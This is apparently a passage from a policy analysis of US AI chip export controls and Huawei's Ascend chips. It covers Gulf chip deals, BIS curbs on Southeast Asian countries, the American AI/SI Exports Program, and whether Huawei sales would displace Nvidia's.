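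Few countries could offer as much as the UAE. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it isn't obvious what the United States got even from the Emirati deal. TNW describes Washington as happy to trade chips for diplomatic outcomes. If so, a government in Bangkok or Jakarta can't use the Emirati deal to judge its own chances, because it doesn't know what Washington would want in return.

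Qatar got its own agreement on 23 November 2026, four days after the new controls took effect in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with rules on physical and remote access and on checking customers' identities. Only 100,000 of these are for Qatar's national AI company, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The November rule for Malaysia also favours American companies, since it exempts American-owned buyers that file reports. A country can therefore host many Nvidia chips but control relatively few of them.

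That is the only argument for Huawei that might appeal in the Gulf, but it is weak there. Qatar's 100,000 chips are almost nine times as many as Malaysia's possible order, and are probably much faster. Buying a few thousand 910Cs as insurance could put the whole allowance at risk, especially if Qatar has given guarantees like HUMAIN's.

Washington hasn't published exactly what G42 and HUMAIN had to do to get their chips approved. In January 2026, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* called for a clear roadmap for chip exports to the Gulf and suggested that the approvals would set a precedent for other regions. Publishing the conditions would also help Washington compete with Huawei. A government that knew the requirements for getting 35,000 GB300s could start meeting them, while one that has to guess may prefer a supplier with fewer requirements.

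### States under the new curbs

Thailand and Indonesia are more plausible followers because the November rule lists them alongside Malaysia. Huawei had already approached Thai buyers in 2025. A Thai ministry that wanted its own AI system and couldn't get a delivery date for Nvidia servers would have good reason to ask about Huawei again.

It would be hard to say, though, that Thailand was following Malaysia, because Thailand might have turned to Huawei even if Malaysia had never considered it. Malaysia's example would matter mainly by showing Thai officials how BIS responds. Malaysia's influence would be clearer if another country ordered from Huawei soon afterward despite having no trouble getting Nvidia chips.

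The curbs may also ease before anyone responds to them. If BIS approves most applications from local companies within a few months, Huawei will lose much of its opportunity. If it mostly approves American-owned data centres, Thai and Indonesian ministries can still rent Nvidia computing from them, and only ministries that insist on a local operator will have to look elsewhere.

Countries outside the list have a different reason for caution, because BIS allows the commerce secretary to add any country after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS listed the current countries because it sees a high risk that buyers will divert Nvidia chips, which is unrelated to buying Huawei's. But a Vietnamese or Philippine official might reasonably worry that a Huawei order would draw attention that leads to a listing.

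Brazil, also on the list, needs Malaysia's example less because it is reportedly already building an AI supercomputer with Chinese technology. Singapore, the fifth country listed, seems unlikely to follow. Its main operators chose Ericsson and Nokia for their national 5G networks, and it has close defence ties with the United States.

### States that need a loan

A poor country could start with one 384-chip system, which costs about $8 million. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost roughly $490,000 a year, excluding cooling. If the system worked as well as in Huawei's tests, it could handle most of what a small government wants from AI.

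A larger data centre would need financing. The BIS warning covers lenders too, so a bank with American business would probably refuse, and Huawei would have to bring in a Chinese lender. Chinese state banks have reportedly offered credit to Huawei's customers before, but no one has published loan terms for an Ascend sale. Finance ministries across Africa would be more interested in the first such loan than in anything TM could tell them about failure rates.

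These countries are less exposed to American retaliation because few have much Nvidia-based industry to lose. But they often depend on Washington for other things, including aid, debt relief and votes at the International Monetary Fund. Many may also decide that renting computing abroad, from an American cloud company or Huawei, makes more sense than borrowing to buy chips that will be out of date before the loan is repaid.

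### What the United States offers

The United States had few policy tools for such buyers until July 2025, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Under the resulting programme, consortia of companies put together packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications. The administration first called it the American AI Exports Program, then replaced "AI" with "SI" when it adopted the term "Super Intelligence" in autumn 2026.

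Companies had submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program by the end of June 2026, three times as many as officials expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The Commerce Department named 33 consortia on 16 November, 16 months after Trump's order. American commercial diplomats will offer foreign governments the consortia's packages from a "menu", Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The chosen packages also get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing.

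So far the programme has produced mostly plans. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that selection gives a consortium government support but not an export contract. According to Just Security, the first project the administration marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a rich ally that already had American suppliers. In late August The Next Web could find no deal in the developing world. Officials have also warned that the Commerce and State departments lack the staff for this much commercial diplomacy.

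The loans are just as uncertain. Just Security lists the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and the US Trade and Development Agency as sources of financing, loan guarantees and political risk insurance. A priority referral may speed up an application to one of them, but the lender still has to judge whether the borrower can repay. Just Security describes a dilemma in which the projects that would never happen without government help are the most likely to end up costing more than they are worth, while the countries where Chinese competition is strongest are also the most eager to keep both suppliers.

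Some of the packages would also fail to protect a buyer like Malaysia from American access to its data. Salesforce, a business-software company, is offering AI agents on its own cloud, which uses American infrastructure. The CLOUD Act would apply to it directly. Just Security warns that such offers can provoke a backlash, and cites France as an example. The French government put its national health data platform on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible American access, and eventually switched to a domestic supplier.

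A newer part of the programme would suit Malaysia better. From 30 November, companies could apply for support for a single deal and supply only the parts the buyer wants. An American consortium could offer TM a set of Nvidia servers and leave TM in sole charge of the data. The faster export review might also solve the licence problem that the November rule created. If a second tender goes ahead, this is probably the strongest American offer Malaysia could get. Other governments could copy such a deal more easily than the UAE's, because it wouldn't depend on having helped in a war.

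### Would Huawei's sales replace American ones?

Just Security argues that Washington should support only deals that wouldn't happen without its help. The same test is useful for Huawei's exports, because an Ascend sale replaces an American one only if the buyer would otherwise have bought American chips.

A Huawei order in Malaysia would replace an American sale almost one for one if the licence allowed TM to get Nvidia chips in time. Otherwise, Huawei would be supplying computing that Malaysia would have gone without or rented from an American cloud. Xu says Huawei's few foreign customers so far include both buyers that could get Nvidia chips in time and buyers that couldn't. Sales to poorer states on Chinese credit mostly wouldn't replace American sales, because American companies have shown little interest in those markets.

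Huawei currently sells every chip it can make, so each 910C it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese companies and doesn't add to the world's computing. Some American officials might privately accept such exports, since an order for 11,520 chips would move a little computing from Chinese AI developers to Kuala Lumpur.

Nvidia would lose little revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's, so if Huawei exported a tenth of them and every one replaced a sale of American chips, Nvidia would lose less than 0.4 per cent of its volume. If Nvidia had too few chips to meet demand, it would sell the chips Huawei had displaced to other buyers.

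The larger risk to American companies is losing later orders. A ministry that has spent two years adapting its programs to CANN has a reason to buy Ascend again, and by then Huawei may have more and better chips to sell. Huawei's small early sales to countries that Nvidia can't or won't serve could therefore lead to Nvidia losing larger sales around 2030. That depends partly on software that neither government controls, such as DeepSeek's tools for running the same code on Nvidia and Ascend chips. These tools make it easier to try Huawei's chips but would make it just as easy to switch away from them.
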